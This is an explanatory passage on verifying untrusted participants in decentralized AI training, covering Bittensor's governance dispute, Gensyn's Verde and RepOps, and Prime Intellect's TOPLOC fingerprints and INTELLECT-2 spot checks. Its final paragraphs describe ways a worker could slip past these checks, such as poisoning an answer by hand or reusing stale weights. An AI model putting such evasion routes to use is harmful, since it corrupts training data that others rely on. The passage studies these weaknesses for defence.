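Anyone could contribute to these runs, but far fewer parties controlled them. On Bittensor, several validators score the peers and a consensus rule combines their scores. In the first Templar run, however, the validator with the largest stake chose the list of top peers and supplied the official checkpoints. All updates passed through commercial cloud storage. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* adds that the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor, controls the blockchain's consensus mechanism.

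Validators can free-ride too by copying one another's scores instead of testing anything. According to CVJ.CH, Bittensor has encrypted the scores since July 2024 and reveals them only later, a precaution similar to the one in BTARD's coin toss.

None of this protects participants from whoever controls the rewards. Covenant AI left Bittensor after the 72-billion-parameter run. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the network's public image suggests. Covenant AI also said, among other complaints, that Bittensor had suspended payments to its projects. Bittensor's token lost about 18% of its value. BTC-ECHO stresses that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. Dare and Steeves had both co-written the original Gauntlet paper.

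### Verde: finding the first wrong operation

Gensyn's Verde is for a client that wants a specific computation done correctly. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes match, it accepts the result. If they don't, a referee with little computing power finds out in two phases who is wrong.

In the first phase, the referee looks for the training step where the two providers first disagree. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each provider has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps.

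1. Both providers send hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The hashes match up to step 2,800 but differ at step 3,200.
2. Both rerun these 400 steps and send a hash for every twentieth step. The first difference is now between steps 2,960 and 2,980.
3. Both rerun these 20 steps and send a hash for each one. The first difference appears at step 2,967.

Each provider has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job. The referee has only compared short strings.

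In the second phase, the providers send hashes for every operation in step 2,967, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If one provider used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can prove this without repeating the calculation. If both used the same input but got different outputs, the referee recomputes that one operation. Gensyn estimates that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

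Verde needs only one honest provider, whereas majority voting fails once most providers are dishonest. If all providers agree on a false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. If each provider cheated independently with a probability of 20%, two providers would both cheat 4% of the time, and three would all cheat 0.8% of the time. But providers may collude, or use the same data centre and suffer the same fault. Gensyn lists this among the remaining practical problems. A provider that can see another's hash before submitting its own could also copy it.

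### The cost of identical arithmetic

Gensyn's library RepOps fixes the order of additions wherever it affects rounding, so that honest providers get identical results. This prevents a GPU from doing some of the additions in parallel. The table shows how much longer training took with RepOps than with ordinary software.

| Model | On an A100, a data-centre GPU | On a T4, an older and smaller GPU |
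|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 312% longer | 258% longer |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 67% longer | 374% longer |

Because two providers do the same job, training the Llama model takes about 3.3 times the normal computation on A100s and 9.5 times on T4s. This is a large overhead, but cryptographic proofs multiply the computation by at least 10,000, according to Gensyn.

In principle, an honest provider can't lose a dispute, but this depends on RepOps reproducing every operation exactly, and a hardware fault would look the same as cheating. The version Gensyn published works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, so it couldn't have checked Covenant-72B's peers, which each used at least eight GPUs.

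Gensyn measured the library's speed, but not how it performs in a market with paid strangers. It leaves designing rewards to future work, including how to pay providers for taking part in disputes. The deterrence condition therefore can't yet be applied to Verde, although a dispute would identify exactly whose stake to take.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint for generated text

Prime Intellect, a company that organizes distributed training, gave strangers a task that is easier to check. For INTELLECT-2, strangers used the model only to generate answers to maths and coding problems, and a trusted cluster did the reinforcement learning. The main risk was that a worker would use a smaller or compressed model to save money.

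*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a compact fingerprint that shows which model processed a text. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the activations of the model's last layer and records the positions and values of the 128 largest. The worker then stores these 128 points as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through them. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations.

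A validator runs the same model on the finished text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. The check is up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the worker has to generate them one by one.

TOPLOC tolerates small numerical differences, so the arithmetic doesn't have to be identical. It uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much.

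| What the worker did | Exponents that differed |
|---|---|
| Used the right model, with different GPUs or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Used a different model | At least 125 |

In these tests, TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives. But Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at Prime Intellect, chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in their own experiments. They also warn that 8-bit arithmetic is hard to distinguish from the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and that TOPLOC may miss slight changes to a model.

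The second weakness could matter in reinforcement learning, where the model changes only slightly at each step. A worker that kept using old weights to avoid downloading 62 gigabytes of new ones might still pass. This would probably do little harm if the weights were only a few steps old. In a preliminary test with a smaller model, Prime Intellect found that answers from weights up to four steps old didn't slow learning.

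### Spot checks in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model. Producing the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%. Validators checked a random selection of the submitted answers, usually within a minute. If a file failed the check, the worker lost its stake and its place in the project.

The project added further checks for cheats that a fingerprint would miss.

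- A worker could stop early to save computing time. Each answer therefore has to reach the maximum length or end with an end marker to which the model gives a probability above 10%.
- A worker could choose easy problems. A formula based on its address and the current step therefore determines which problems it gets.
- A worker could write the answer with a small model and then run the large one over it to produce a valid fingerprint. Validators therefore look at how likely the large model considered each token. If it wrote the text itself, most of these probabilities are close to 1, whereas another model's text produces a second cluster near 0.

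Prime Intellect kept the training cluster, the validators, the servers that distribute the model and the system that assigns tasks under central control. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this creates single points of failure. Central control also means that workers never send gradients, so most of the attacks on averaging don't apply.

A worker could still poison an answer by inserting a sentence by hand and running the correct model over the result, and the fingerprint would match. The probability check tests for a pattern across the answer, which a few unlikely words may not change. The token-by-token check that Blagoev and colleagues tested caught only about 20% of the answers with false sums. A worker, like their long-answer attacker, could also choose among many answers to its assigned problem, because the formula doesn't fix the random seed.
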